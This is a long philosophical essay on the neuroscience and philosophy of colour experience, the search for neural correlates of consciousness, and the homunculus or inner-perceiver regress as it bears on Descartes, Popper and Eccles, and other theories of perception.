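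In a modern version, researchers would measure how different many colours look from one another to people, and how much the activity patterns for the same colours differ in one brain area. They would then align the two sets of differences without using colour labels. If this matched the colours correctly in one area but not in others, that area would be a better candidate for the bridge locus.

In July 2026, Li and colleagues reported that the pattern of high-frequency activity that distinguishes colours in the macaque inferior temporal cortex stays stable as long as the colour is visible. The patterns for shapes differed more between animals. A stable pattern is useful for the programme because a colour normally looks the same from one moment to the next. But with only three colours, the neural structure is just a triangle, and three smells might form the same one. A convincing alignment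 would need many more colours, and ideally similarity judgments from the same animals.

If it succeeded, the programme could explain some facts about phenomenal character, such as why orange looks more like red than like blue, by showing that the neural state for orange is closer to the one for red. This explanation assumes Müller's axiom, or what Teller called the Similarity proposition. Teller did not think it was logically necessary, but she doubted that visual science could do without it.

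Teller was more critical of a premise she called Analogy, that neural data explain perceptual data if the two look alike. Her example was Mach bands, the illusory light and dark stripes at the two ends of a gradual change in brightness. Some cells in the retina fire most and least at about those places, and textbooks often present this as the explanation. Teller objected that nobody had shown that the match extends to other facts about brightness, or explained how the pattern survives the later stages of the visual system. A close match between neural and experiential structure would raise the same questions. Alignment across 93 colours would be much stronger evidence than a resemblance between two curves, but it would still be only a resemblance until someone explained why neural similarity should produce similarity in how things look.

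### What structure leaves open

*New Scientist* called the work of Kawakita and colleagues "the strongest evidence yet" that people have the same subjective experiences of colour. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* disputes this conclusion. The usual objection is that a structure specifies places but not what fills them. The toy model has three places, with grey in the middle. Warm, neutral and cold sensations could fill these places just as well as red, grey and green, so the structure doesn't even imply that the experiences are visual.

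Defenders can reply that the toy model is too small. Real colours also have relations to brightness, shapes and places, and perhaps to emotions and the other senses. Each additional relation excludes some alternatives, and temperature would soon be among them. People who think that a quality consists of its relations will say that a complete set would exclude everything except the look of red, but those who think that a colour has an intrinsic look will say that another quality, perhaps one no human has ever experienced, could have all the same relations. Similarity ratings cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what a complete set of ratings would establish.

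The 2024 study gives another reason for caution. It found structural correspondences between the colour similarity ratings of GPT-4, a language model, and those of people with typical vision. Few people would infer that GPT-4 experiences red. The model learned from text by people who see colours, so it could have acquired the structure of their descriptions without having experiences. Defenders of the programme can answer that the relevant structure is in a system's internal states, not its answers, but then similarity ratings are only indirect evidence of that structure, even for people.

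### Has the search for correlates reached an impasse?

In 1998 Christof Koch bet Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded. Bannert told Dolan that he would bet on another 25 years without one. Fitch and colleagues are more optimistic, and expect that things that now seem inexplicable will become less so. They argue that too much attention to the hard problem has distracted researchers from testable questions about what consciousness does and how it evolved.

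Critics used to complain that nobody had tested theories of consciousness. The Cogitate Consortium has now tested two, and neither theory's central predictions survived intact. In October 2026, *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argued that the measurements are a more important problem than the faults people usually find in the theories, which are that they are too vague or too easy to defend. The workspace theory shares its prediction about the prefrontal cortex with some higher-order theories, on which an experience is conscious because the brain represents it in a further state. A failure to decode something from prefrontal activity therefore counts against several theories at once, and a success would not have shown which of them was right.

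This is a fair criticism of how much the test could establish, but it does not show that the search is at an impasse. Before the experiment, supporters of the workspace theory expected a second ignition when an image disappears, and they now have to explain its absence or change the theory. The new measurements that the criticism calls for are also under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons much more freely than in people. But animals can't describe what they see, so these experiments will need stronger assumptions to connect the recordings with experience.

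Even a perfect neural correlate would leave the explanatory gap open, and so would more precise recordings. Researchers would have better data to which they could apply the linking propositions, but they would still be assuming those propositions rather than deriving them from the data.

### Which kind of completeness the results advance

Olo contributes most clearly to predictive completeness because it was a successful prediction. The rivalry experiments and the Cogitate test contribute by narrowing down which neural activity a predictive theory should use. Bannert and Bartels predict which light a person is looking at, and their work helps predict the person's experience only if similar brains have similar experiences.

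The similarity studies come closest to a complete explanation. Combined with matching neural data, they could show why one colour looks more like another than like a third, and the asymmetries could show why red and green are not interchangeable. But these explanations all assume that similar neural states go with similar looks. Levine asks why that should be so, and why the states have any look at all.

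None of the results helps decide whether a physical account leaves out anything that exists, because physicalists would predict the same colour matches, brain scans and similarity ratings as property dualists who believe in psychophysical laws.

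## The regress of inner perceivers

Bannert and Bartels worked out which colour a person was looking at by examining a recording of that person's brain activity. The person saw the colour without examining their own brain activity. Explaining perception by saying that something inside the head reads the brain's activity, as the researchers did, to find out what is in front of the eyes is circular, because reading is itself a way of perceiving.

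### The argument

The objection has the following form:

1. A subject perceives an object only by means of an inner item that stands for it.
2. The inner item helps only if the subject perceives it.
3. Premise 1 holds of all perceiving, including the perceiving of inner items.
4. So to perceive anything, a subject must perceive infinitely many things.

Suppose Ann sees a tomato. Under premise 1, she sees it by means of an inner item, such as a red image, and under premise 2, she must perceive that image. Premise 3 then requires a second item that stands for the image. She must perceive that item too, which requires a third, and so on. Seeing the tomato would therefore require infinitely many acts of perception, which nobody completes. If people do see tomatoes, at least one premise is false.

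The argument also assumes that each inner item differs from the earlier ones. If the red image could stand for itself, the series would stop there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* makes a similar point about the natural numbers. The rule that every number has a successor produces an infinite series only with further axioms that prevent the series from returning to an earlier number. The assumption is reasonable for pictures, since a portrait of Ann is not a portrait of itself, but it is less obvious for awareness.

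None of the premises refers to what the subject is made of, so the argument applies to a soul as much as to a region of cortex. A dualist who uses the regress against materialism therefore has to name a premise that is true of brains but not of souls.

### When an infinite series is vicious

Some infinite series are harmless. If it is true that the tomato is red, then it is also true that this is true, and so on without end, but the tomato's colour doesn't depend on any of the later truths. In the series of perceivings, however, each one depends on the next.

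The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of dependence with a bag of sugar that someone borrows from a neighbour, who borrowed it from another neighbour, and so on. If the chain ends, the sugar came from the last person, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, the first borrower has gained a bag of sugar that nobody has lost.

Some philosophers think that even such a series can explain something. Graham Priest imagines an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it is active. If they are all active, there is an explanation for why each one is active, but nothing in the row explains why they are all active rather than all passive. Ricki Bliss likewise holds that whether a regress is vicious depends on what we wanted to explain. If they are right, Ann's perceiving an image might explain her perceiving a tomato, but it still wouldn't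 explain how anyone perceives anything, which a theory of perception is supposed to do.

Bob Hale's distinction between transmissive and non-transmissive explanations helps locate the fault. An explanation of why one thing has a feature is transmissive if it relies on something else having the same feature. Under Premise 2, the explanation of perceiving is transmissive, because the image helps Ann see the tomato only by being something she perceives. If the image helped in some other way, she might still be able to perceive it, for instance on a scanner's screen, but her seeing the tomato would not depend on that.

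An infinite series of inner perceivers could not fit in a brain either, because a brain has finitely many neurons. If each perceiver took some minimum time, nobody would ever finish perceiving anything, yet a person can recognise a tomato in a fraction of a second. A soul might not have these limits, so these objections are a bigger problem for materialists than for dualists, but the regress fails to explain perceiving on either view.

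The journal article *Infinite Regress Arguments*, which has the same title as the encyclopedia article, distinguishes two uses of such arguments. They can refute a universal claim, such as premise 3, or show that a proposed solution never solves its problem. Critics of inner viewers usually argue in the second way.

### A viewer inside the head

In 1971, the philosopher Anthony Kenny named the simplest version of the mistake the homunculus fallacy. A homunculus is a little man, and the fallacy is to explain what a human being does in terms of a smaller one inside. Kenny's main example in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain* (2013) is vision. The eye forms an image of the scene on the retina, and Descartes warned his readers not to conclude that we have another pair of eyes inside the brain to look at it. Kenny thinks Descartes then ignored his own warning by explaining sight as the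 soul's encounter with an image in the pineal gland, a small structure deep in the brain.

Kenny has no objection to "images in the brain" if the phrase means patterns of activity that a neurophysiologist can map onto the scene. He finds the fallacy in the further claim that seeing consists in the mind seeing these patterns. This claim leaves unexplained how people see things, which, Kenny writes, "turns up grinning and unexplained in the shape of the manikin". The claim sounds illuminating because we picture the mind looking at its image as a person looks at a painting, and we already know that people can see paintings.

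Kenny makes a similar point about the idea that we recognise a friend by comparing her face with a mental picture. He suggests replacing the mental picture with a physical one, such as a photograph. We would then have to recognise the photograph as a picture of her, so the problem of explaining recognition returns. He thinks the mental version seemed to explain more only because it was so vague.

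This refutes the view that a person recognises the friend by first recognising the picture, but it doesn't rule out stored patterns. An automatic passport gate compares a traveller's face with a stored file, and no part of the gate has to recognise the file as a picture of the traveller. The comparison is a calculation whose result opens the gate. A stored pattern in the brain could work similarly, and an explanation that mentioned it would not be transmissive.

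Kenny observes that writers now usually give the homunculus's job to the brain, as when they say that brains ask questions, decode signals and construct hypotheses. He prefers to say that a person sees and that the brain is the "vehicle" of that ability, as the brake mechanism is the vehicle of a car's ability to slow down. The car is what slows down, and the brakes enable it to do so in a way that an engineer can explain.

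### Observing one's own sensations

Few people would defend a little man in the pineal gland, but in the first half of the twentieth century many philosophers held the subtler view that we are directly aware only of sense data, such as patches of colour in the visual field. For example, they argued that someone looking at a tilted round plate seems to see something elliptical. Since the plate is round, they concluded, the elliptical thing must be something else.

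Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, replies that this theory confuses having a sensation with observing something. His argument is as follows:

1. To observe anything, a person must have at least one sensation. Nobody can watch a horse race without getting a glimpse of it.
2. According to the theory, to have a visual sensation is to observe a patchwork of colours.
3. So to observe the patchwork, the person must have another sensation, which consists in observing another item, "and so on for ever".

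Ryle concludes that sensations are ingredients of observation and cannot be observations. If all clothes consist of stitches, he says, it is absurd to call the stitches very small clothes. He also points out that people talk of listening carefully, listening from a motive or stopping watching a race, but not of having a tingle carefully or refraining from feeling a pain. If a tingle were an object that people inspected, they could get rid of the discomfort by ending the inspection.

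A sense-datum theorist can reject the first step by holding that people need sensations to observe horse races but not to be aware of sense data, which they simply intuit. Ryle answers that such a person would be an "angelic and impassive contemplator" who might come across tickles without being ticklish. He says this defence stops the regress only by explaining sensations as something that involves no sensations.

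That answer is too quick, because the theorist can say that being directly aware of a tickle is the same thing as feeling it. No one could then be aware of a tickle in this way without feeling it, and the regress would stop at the first sense datum. But the theorist does not explain how this direct awareness works, and a critic can ask why people could not be directly aware of tomatoes instead. The usual answer appeals to illusions. For example, a plate is round, but what the person is aware of seems to be elliptical, so it cannot be the plate.

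Ryle therefore says that "it looks elliptical" compares how the tilted plate looks with how an untilted elliptical plate would look. The sentence doesn't describe a second, elliptical object. We say that the nearer of two aeroplanes looks faster, but not that it has a faster look. A squinting man who reports that there might be two candles is describing how one candle looks by comparing it with how pairs of candles look to other people. Ryle adds that the noun "look" already refers to seeing, as "nibble" refers to eating, so it is as odd to speak of seeing looks as of eating nibbles.

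Ryle's account shows that we can describe illusions without believing in sense data, and it removes the inner objects that would start the regress. It does nothing to close the explanatory gap, because Ryle explains how one thing looks by mentioning how other things look. If the same tomato looks red to Ann and green to Ben, both could truthfully say that it looks the way ripe tomatoes normally look.

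### Being aware of seeing

A regress can arise even if there are no images or sense data. People who see something are usually aware that they see it. If this awareness is a second act of perceiving, and they must be aware of that act too, they will need a third, and so on.

In *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), written around 350 BC, Aristotle asks whether we are aware of seeing by sight itself or by another sense. He gives two reasons against another sense. First, to perceive sight, it would also have to perceive colour, which sight perceives, so we would have two senses for colour. Second, we could then ask how we are aware of that other sense, and either the series of senses never ends or some sense is aware of itself. Aristotle thinks that if some sense must be aware of itself, we should say that sight, the first in the series, is aware of itself. He therefore denies the general argument's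 claim that each item in the series must be new.

The claim that sight perceives itself raises a difficulty. What we see is coloured, so whatever does the seeing would have to be coloured too. Aristotle offers two answers. The first is that "perceiving by sight" covers more than seeing colours, since we also tell by sight that a room is dark. The second is that the organ of sight does become coloured in a way, because it receives the colour of the object without its matter.

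Readers disagree about what Aristotle thought we were aware of. Caston (2002), in *Aristotle on Consciousness*, relates the passage to a modern debate over whether consciousness is an intrinsic feature of a mental state or depends on a further state directed at it. Trubowitz (2025), in *Aristotle on Perceptual Self-Consciousness*, argues that for Aristotle, to perceive that we see is to perceive that an external object is apparent to us through our eyes, not to be aware of the mind's own states. Air carries the sound of a bell but has no sound of its own, so what we hear in the air is the bell. Similarly, the colour in the eye is the tomato's colour, and by perceiving it we perceive the tomato. If Trubowitz is right, the inner item does not come between the perceiver and the object.

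Sorabji, in *Autoconsciência como regressiva infinitamente*, distinguishes a regress of faculties from a regress of acts, and finds the second the more plausible threat. This matters because Aristotle's solution might deal only with the first. A single sense that perceives itself can end the series of senses, but it might still have to perform endless acts: seeing the tomato, being aware of seeing it, being aware of that awareness, and so on. The series of acts ends only if seeing and being aware of seeing are a single act, or if the person is unaware of some act in the series. Aristotle had material for the second answer in his remark, cited by Trubowitz, that people who are frightened or deep in thought fail to perceive things right in front of them.

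The Yoga Sutras, an ancient Sanskrit text, contain a similar argument with a different conclusion. Prasada (1924), in *Yoga-sutras (with Vyasa and Vachaspati Mishra)*, translates it with commentaries from the seventh and ninth centuries. The opponents are Buddhists who deny a lasting self and suggest that each moment of the mind is known by the next. Sutra IV.21 objects that this would lead to endless cognitions of cognitions and to a confusion of memories. *Yoga-sutras (Vedanta Commentaries)* explains that if mind B knows mind A, then a mind C must know B, a mind D must know C, and so on, like reflections in a room with mirrors on every wall.

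Vachaspati Mishra, the later commentator, argues that B cannot reveal an earlier cognition unless something perceives B, just as nobody can reach a man at the far end of a rod without taking hold of the rod. The objection about memory is that each cognition would leave its own memory, so someone trying to remember a tomato would have many similar memories and no way to tell them apart. The commentators conclude that a self, the *purusha*, knows the mind and needs no further knower.

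Vachaspati's premise is the weak point. A camera can photograph a room without a second camera photographing the first, and a Buddhist can say that one moment of mind reveals another without itself being revealed. A person could then reflect on the later moment, but wouldn't have to, and a series that continues only as long as someone keeps reflecting is harmless. The argument from memory is better, because people don't find the many memories that an infinite series would produce. But their absence is evidence only that the series does not occur, which the Buddhist can accept without accepting a *purusha*.

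The *purusha* also stops the regress only if it is exempt from the rule that a knower needs another knower. The commentators justify the exemption by arguing that the mind is by nature an object and so needs something else to know it. If something can know without a further knower, though, a critic following Aristotle's advice will ask why the mind that sees the tomato cannot.

### Does a neural code need a reader?

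Brette (2018) argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that neuroscientists' talk of neural codes reintroduces the homunculus, even though they do not believe in one. He defended this argument against many commentators in 2019. *Commentary on Brette*, a proposal for a further reply, quotes his complaint that the coding metaphor is "disconnected from the causal structure of the brain".

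Among the commentators, Mirski and Bickhard state the regress most clearly. A telegraph operator can use Morse code only by knowing the letters, the dots and dashes, and how they correspond. In their view, every encoding needs an interpreter with this kind of knowledge. If the brain contains encodings of tomatoes, their interpreter must already know about tomatoes, but a theory of the mind has to explain how anyone comes to know about them. Brette agrees, and adds that someone would also have to explain how reading the encodings produces an experience. He also finds it odd to say that a brain reads its own activity, since the reading could only consist of that same activity.

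The reply is that later circuits in the brain can use a signal without interpreting it. In the earlier example, an experimenter could tell red tomatoes from green ones by checking whether a neuron had fired at least 11 spikes. Suppose a later cell in a monkey's brain fires whenever it receives that many spikes, and its firing makes the monkey reach for the fruit. The cell's threshold could settle near 11 by trial and error, without anyone knowing how the first neuron responds, if connections grow stronger when a reach brings ripe fruit and weaker when it doesn't. The monkey would then choose as reliably as the experimenter, without anything in its brain looking at the spikes or knowing what they stood for.

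Merker, another commentator, complains that neuroscientists use "code" too loosely, and gives the genetic code as a proper example. Each triplet of nucleotides in a gene corresponds to an amino acid, and other assignments would have worked as well. Cells use this code to make proteins without an interpreter who knows about both nucleotides and amino acids. So the general claim that encodings need a reader is false, unless "reader" can mean a mechanism that responds to them.

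Brette accepts that engineers' questions about noise and redundancy make sense for the conversion of light into signals in the eye, but he resists extending the coding metaphor from there to perception as a whole. Schultz and Gava had defined neural codes as the rules that relate sensory events to neural activity, but denied that the heart encodes running speed, even though its cells fire faster when an animal runs. Brette objects that their definition gives no reason to exclude the heart. A defender can supply one by saying that activity is a signal of running speed only if some later process uses it to adjust to running speed. But then the explanation rests on how the activity is used, and calling it a code adds little. This is close to Brette's own proposal to understand representation through processes with certain properties.

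The dispute also bears on the attempt to explain colour experience by relations among neural states. Lehky and Sereno suggest that the brain might code by such relations instead of by single responses. Brette answers that the responses stand in these relations, but only an observer notices them. The neural state for orange may be closer to the state for red than to the state for blue, but that doesn't mean the brain contains a statement that it is. The closeness can have an effect without such a statement, as it does if a monkey that has learned to reach for red fruit is also inclined to reach for orange fruit. Showing that the brain can use signals without a reader still doesn't explain whether such effects could make orange look more like red, which is a question about the explanatory gap.

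### Can a brain see?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that much neuroscience makes no sense even before a regress begins. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they accuse their opponents of a "mereological fallacy", which is ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole. In their view, saying that an animal's brain sees is like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. Their main reason is that the concept of seeing is tied to behaviour. An animal shows that it sees by looking under hedges, moving closer to things and leaping away from predators, and a brain can do none of this.

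Bennett and Hacker reject neural codes and maps on similar grounds. They say a code requires encoders and decoders who agree on conventions. A scientist can work out past climates from tree rings, but nobody encoded that information in the trunk. Points in the visual field correspond to places in the visual cortex, and Dennett holds that the brain uses this arrangement as a map. Bennett and Hacker answer that using a map involves reading it, and that a brain cannot read because it has no eyes.

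This is too strict as a rule about words. It would forbid biologists to speak of a genetic code, since no one agreed on its conventions, yet biologists can say exactly what they mean by the phrase. Similarly, a circuit could use a map without reading it if the position of activity in the cortex determined where the eyes turned next.

Dennett defends applying such words more widely. He says that parts of the brain do things so like guessing and deciding that scientists may use these words for them in a weaker sense, just as a small child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can answer questions about her father and point to his office, which no part of a brain can do. They joke that a brain resembles an ocean at least as much, since both have waves. But a circuit that weighs uncertain signals and so changes what an animal does has something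 important in common with a person who guesses. Bennett and Hacker are still right that "the hippocampus sort of remembers" explains nothing until someone describes what the hippocampus does. Dennett's answer, that one can break a clever inner agent down into ever simpler ones, depends on such descriptions.

Bennett and Hacker's rule that only the whole human being knows things is harder to apply to patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. *More brain lesions* describes a patient who holds a screw in his left hand and says that it is a matchbox, but whose left hand reliably picks out a picture of a screw. It is hard to say whether he knows he is holding a screw. Bennett and Hacker think it doesn't help to say that one hemisphere knows what the other does not, because the cut between them already explains as much as anyone can at present. They may be right, but their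 rule does not clearly settle whether the patient knows.

The mereological fallacy is also a different mistake from the regress. "The visual cortex sees the tomato" may misuse "sees", but it starts a regress only if the cortex's seeing is meant to explain the person's. Someone who insists that only whole people see avoids the fallacy, but still starts the regress if they explain seeing as people observing their own brain signals.

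Bennett and Hacker also question whether seeing has a phenomenal character. Seeing a lamp post, they say, doesn't normally feel like anything, and we tell experiences apart by what they are experiences of. They accuse the philosopher John Searle of confusing what a smell is like with what it is like to smell it. Even if they are right, the explanatory gap remains. Levine asked why apples look red and cucumbers green, and we can ask that without mentioning any feeling besides the look of the apple. Ann and Ben see the same tomato, so which object they see does not determine how it looks to each of them.

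### Which premise to give up

Direct realists reject premise 1. They hold that people perceive tomatoes directly, not by means of inner items that represent them. They can accept everything neuroscientists have found about the visual system, because V4 could be necessary for sight without its activity representing what a person sees. But they have to explain illusion and hallucination, in which things look a certain way although nothing in front of the eyes is that way.

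Defenders of causal accounts reject premise 2. They accept that inner states stand for things in the world, but hold that these states help through their effects, as the spikes in the monkey's brain did, not by being perceived. Most neuroscientists probably mean something like this when they speak of codes. A causal account still needs to explain what makes a pattern of spikes stand for the tomato rather than, for instance, the light or the cone responses that also helped cause it.

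Sense-datum theorists reject premise 3. They accept that we perceive a tomato by being aware of an inner item, but say that we are aware of that item directly. This stops the regress after one step, but relies on a form of awareness that they cannot explain further. Aristotle does not dispute the three premises, at least for awareness of seeing, but rejects the unstated assumption that each step needs something new.

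The premises do not say what perceivers are made of, so dualists can avoid the regress in the same ways. A substance dualist might reject premise 2 by holding that the brain causes experiences in a soul that never perceives the brain. Or the dualist might reject premise 3 by holding that the soul is directly aware of patterns in the brain, but would then have to explain why a soul can be directly aware of those patterns and not of a tomato.

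## Whether a non-material mind must perceive the brain

The inner-perceiver regress arises for a non-material mind only if the mind sees by perceiving something in the brain. Descartes denied that the mind sees this way, though parts of his account are hard to reconcile with that denial. In 1977 the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles defended a form of dualism in which the mind reads the brain.

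### Movements "ordained by nature"

Descartes explained his theory of vision in the *Optics* (1637), much of which appears in English in *The Philosophical Writings of Descartes*. He describes replacing the back of a dead animal's eye with something thin and white, on which a picture of the scene appears. He says that a similar picture forms in a living eye and passes into the brain, where it still partly resembles the scene.

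Descartes denies that the soul looks at this picture with "yet other eyes within our brain". In his view, the movements that make up the picture act directly on the soul, and nature has ordained that they give it certain sensations. The force of the movements produces the sensation of light, and their manner produces that of colour.

People struck in the eye see sparks, even in the dark. Descartes concludes that the sensation comes from the motion of the optic nerve, whatever causes that motion. He adds that the same blow to the ear might make someone hear a sound. Since a blow is nothing like a spark, the movements need not resemble the sensations they cause. Pictures in the eye usually contain ovals and rhombuses when we see circles and squares.

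Descartes thus rejects the premise that an inner item helps only if the subject perceives it. Kenny accused him of ignoring his own warning about eyes in the brain, but in the *Optics* account of colour, the soul never inspects the movements that affect it. The charge fits the earlier *Treatise on Man* better, where Descartes says that the soul directly considers figures traced on the pineal gland. Even in the *Optics*, he says that the soul sees "only by means of the brain", which could mean either that the brain causes sight or that the soul sees the brain. His examples suggest that the brain is a cause. He says that dreamers see things that are not there because vapours disturb the brain and arrange its parts as they would be if the things were present, and this arrangement can have its effect without anyone noticing it.

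Descartes also uses the theory to derive a limit on what people can see. Suppose an object has ten thousand parts, each sending light of a different colour to an area at the back of the eye that contains a thousand nerve fibres. Each fibre can move in only one way at a time, so ten parts acting on one fibre produce a single movement. The soul can therefore distinguish at most a thousand colours at once. He thinks this is why a field of countless colours often looks all white or all blue from far away, when its image covers fewer fibres.

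This argument requires only a premise like Brindley's linking hypothesis, that indistinguishable signals cause indistinguishable sensations, so the soul does not have to count or examine the fibres. But the argument does not determine which colours the soul will see. If the movements that now cause red caused green instead, and vice versa, the limit would still be a thousand.

### Does "natural geometry" need an inner reader?

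Descartes gives several explanations of how we see distance. In one, the eye changes shape to focus, and this changes part of the brain. Nature has ordained that this brain change makes the soul perceive the distance, usually without our reflecting on it. He explains colour in the same way.

Another explanation relies on the directions in which the two eyes point. Descartes imagines a blind man holding two sticks that cross at some point. The man does not know how long the sticks are, but he knows the distance between his hands and the angle that each stick makes with the line joining them. From these he can tell where the sticks cross, "as if by a natural geometry". If *b* is the distance between his hands and α and β are the two angles, the crossing point lies at a distance

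d = b × sin α × sin β / sin(α + β)

from the line between his hands. The same formula applies to two eyes turned towards one object. For eyes 6.4 centimetres apart and an object straight ahead, each angle is about 86.3° when the object is half a metre away and 88.2° at one metre. Between ten and twenty metres, the angle changes by less than a tenth of a degree. Descartes knew that the method was unreliable for distant objects. He thought that sight could not give us the idea of a distance much beyond one or two hundred feet, and that this is why the sun and moon look only a foot or two across.

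He adds that we can do the same with one eye by moving it from one place to another, which takes a mental act involving reasoning much like a surveyor's. A surveyor reads the angles from an instrument. If the soul must perceive something in the brain to learn its angles, it is an inner reader and the regress returns. His account of size raises the same difficulty. He says that we judge a thing's size by comparing what we believe about its distance with the size of its image at the back of the eye. Taken literally, this requires the soul to know the size of the image.

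Descartes could have attributed the geometry to the body rather than the soul. An engineer could link the blind man's sticks to a pointer that showed the distance to the point where they cross, and the device would work without any knowledge of trigonometry. If the eye muscles and the brain worked in a similar way, the resulting movement could make the soul perceive a distance, just as other movements make it see red. Some of what Descartes says suggests this, such as his claim that the blind man can attend to the places of objects without knowing or thinking about where his hands are.

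Descartes could also avoid a regress by keeping the reasoning in the soul and saying that the brain makes the soul aware of the angles without the soul looking at anything. But people would then be aware of the angles when they judge a distance, and George Berkeley objected in 1709 that they are not. So natural geometry does not commit Descartes to an inner reader, but it gives the soul unnecessary work.

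### A mind that scans the cortex

In "The Self-conscious Mind and the Brain", a chapter of *The Self and Its Brain*, Popper and Eccles (1977) call their theory "a very strong dualism" and admit that it raises severe scientific problems about how mind and brain interact. Popper made most of the philosophical case, arguing that the physical world (his "World 1") and the world of conscious states ("World 2") affect each other. Eccles, who had shared a Nobel Prize for research on nerve cells, proposed a mechanism for this interaction.

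Eccles thought that the cortex was divided into modules. In a lecture in *The Human Person* (Eccles, 1980), he estimated that the cortex has 10,000 million nerve cells, with about 2,500 in each module, which implies about four million modules. In a passage that the blog post *Self-Conscious Mind* quotes, he describes the mind as "actively engaged in reading out" from the many active centres of the cortex, selecting among them according to its attention.

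Eccles's main reason for believing in such a mind was the unity of experience. Someone looking at a tomato sees one red, round thing, although the brain activity involved is spread over many modules. Closer To Truth's *Popper and Eccles's Interactionist Dualism* explains that Eccles took the mind, rather than the brain, to impose this unity. In the 1980 lecture, he compares the brain to a computer and the self to its programmer. He says that the world and the brain contain no light or colour, only coded information, which becomes an experience of colour when it crosses from World 1 into World 2.

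If the self reads the brain as a programmer reads a computer's memory, it must already know the code, as Mirski and Bickhard's telegraph operator does. Eccles does not say how the self could learn what the patterns of activity in four million modules stand for. The self must also choose which modules to read, apparently before it knows what is in them.

### Dennett's and Sperry's criticisms

Dennett reviewed the book in 1979. According to Closer To Truth's summary, he objected that Popper and Eccles assign the difficult work of integration to the self-conscious mind without explaining how the mind does it. This is the homunculus objection applied to a non-material mind.

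A defender might answer that scientists often propose something before they know how it works, as Gregor Mendel did when he explained inheritance in peas by hereditary "factors" long before anyone knew about DNA. But Mendel could predict the proportions in which different kinds of pea would appear. Eccles's theory implies that experience is unified, but only because he gave the mind the power to unify it.

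The neuroscientist Roger Sperry studied patients after surgeons had cut the fibres between their brain hemispheres. Eccles concluded from this research that the mind interacts only with the dominant hemisphere, which usually controls speech. But according to Closer To Truth, Sperry and two colleagues showed pictures to the other hemisphere alone in 1979. The patients recognised themselves, their relatives and their pets, and their emotional responses suggested that this hemisphere was about as self-aware as the dominant one.

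This result is a problem for Eccles. If the mind unifies experience by reading modules, it should not need nerve fibres between the hemispheres to combine information from both. Yet patients whose fibres have been cut can no longer combine some of that information. Eccles could explain this as long as the mind read only the dominant hemisphere, because information from the other hemisphere would then have to arrive through the fibres. If the mind interacts with both hemispheres, he needs another explanation.

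Sperry (1980) also argued that Popper and Eccles had adopted his account of how mind and brain interact, and that this account did not support dualism. He held that conscious experience is a property of the brain's activity as a whole, and that it affects the nerve cells the way a rolling wheel carries its molecules downhill. He agreed with Eccles that the unity of experience does not come from a similar unity among the nerve cells, but he attributed it to how the whole process functions.

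Sperry doesn't discuss the regress, but his view avoids it. He compares the mind to a rolling wheel, which carries its molecules along without having to perceive them. But someone who knew how all the molecules were arranged and moving could work out that the wheel was rolling, and Sperry gives no comparable way to work out the look of red from the activity of nerve cells.

### Eccles's later theory

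Eccles did reply to a different objection, that a non-material mind could move matter only by adding energy to the brain. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, the chance that it releases a packet of chemical transmitter is usually 0.5 or less. In *The Effect of Silent Thinking on the Cerebral Cortex*, Eccles proposes that the mind raises or lowers this probability without supplying energy. He likens the mind to a probability field in quantum mechanics. Each change would be tiny, but a single cell can have about 10,000 such synapses, and the mind would influence many cells at once. He contrasts this with proposals he considers vaguer, including Sperry's, so by then he no longer saw his theory and Sperry's as the same.

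As evidence that thoughts act on the brain, he cites an experiment in which eight people concentrated on a finger, expecting a faint touch that never came. Blood flow increased in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the finger. But physicalists would expect the same result, because they think paying attention is a brain process, and one brain process can affect another.

This reply does not answer Dennett, because it concerns how the mind acts on the brain, whereas in perception the brain has to affect the mind. Eccles later divided the cortex into some forty million bundles of nerve-cell branches, which he called dendrons, and linked each to a unit of experience, which he called a psychon. According to Theosophy Northwest's *John Eccles on Mind and Brain*, psychons act on dendrons when we will something, and dendrons act on psychons when we perceive.

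If a dendron simply causes its psychon, nothing has to scan the cortex, which stops the regress and brings this version closer to Descartes. But something must then combine up to forty million units of experience into the sight of one tomato. The suggested answer is that psychons interact with one another. If interaction among many units can produce unity in the mind, Eccles needs another reason to deny that it can do so in the brain.

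### Smythies and the inner screen

The neuroscientist John Smythies accepted inner pictures but denied that they lead to a regress. *Brain and Consciousness* (Smythies, 2009) describes the visual field as a roughly round, coloured expanse with a centre. Smythies accepts that nobody will find such a picture in the brain, and concludes that it exists in a space of its own. In his theory, this space and physical space are different cross-sections of a space with more dimensions, as two planes can cut through the same cube. A mechanism like a television's builds the picture from information in the visual cortex, and a Self then experiences it.

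This seems to put a little viewer in front of a little screen. Smythies describes an experiment in which people with half a ping-pong ball over each eye saw a featureless white field, which they most often judged to be about two inches away. He infers that an observer is set back from the visual field.

Smythies answers the homunculus objection with an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Even if seeing a tomato requires an image, it does not follow that experiencing the image requires another image. A long physical process connects the tomato to the image, and a quite different relation connects the image to the Self. Smythies therefore avoids saying that we perceive our sensations. In his view, we perceive tomatoes, and having a sensation is the last step in perceiving them.

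Fodor is right that inner pictures don't have to lead to a regress, but his point doesn't explain how the Self experiences its picture. Smythies defines the Self by asking someone to examine an after-image and notice that there is also a "me" doing the examining. This shows at most that there is a subject, not how the subject is aware of the after-image.

In a second paper, *Philosophy, Perception and Neuroscience*, Smythies (2009) denies that we infer a red rose from a red sensation as we might infer a passer-by from a footprint. He compares perceiving to watching a football match on television, and introspection to examining the coloured dots on the screen. The comparison shows how the same picture can serve for both perception and introspection. But in both cases somebody with eyes is looking at the screen, and a theory of perception would have to replace that part of the comparison.

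### Reading or causing

These theories show why a substance dualist faces a dilemma. If the mind learns about the tomato by reading the brain, it must distinguish patterns of activity and know what each stands for. Those abilities are much of what a theory of perception should explain. Neuroscientists can study how a circuit distinguishes two patterns, but dualists have not proposed any comparable process in a soul. Descartes thought the soul had no parts, so he could not explain how it reads the brain by describing how its parts work together.

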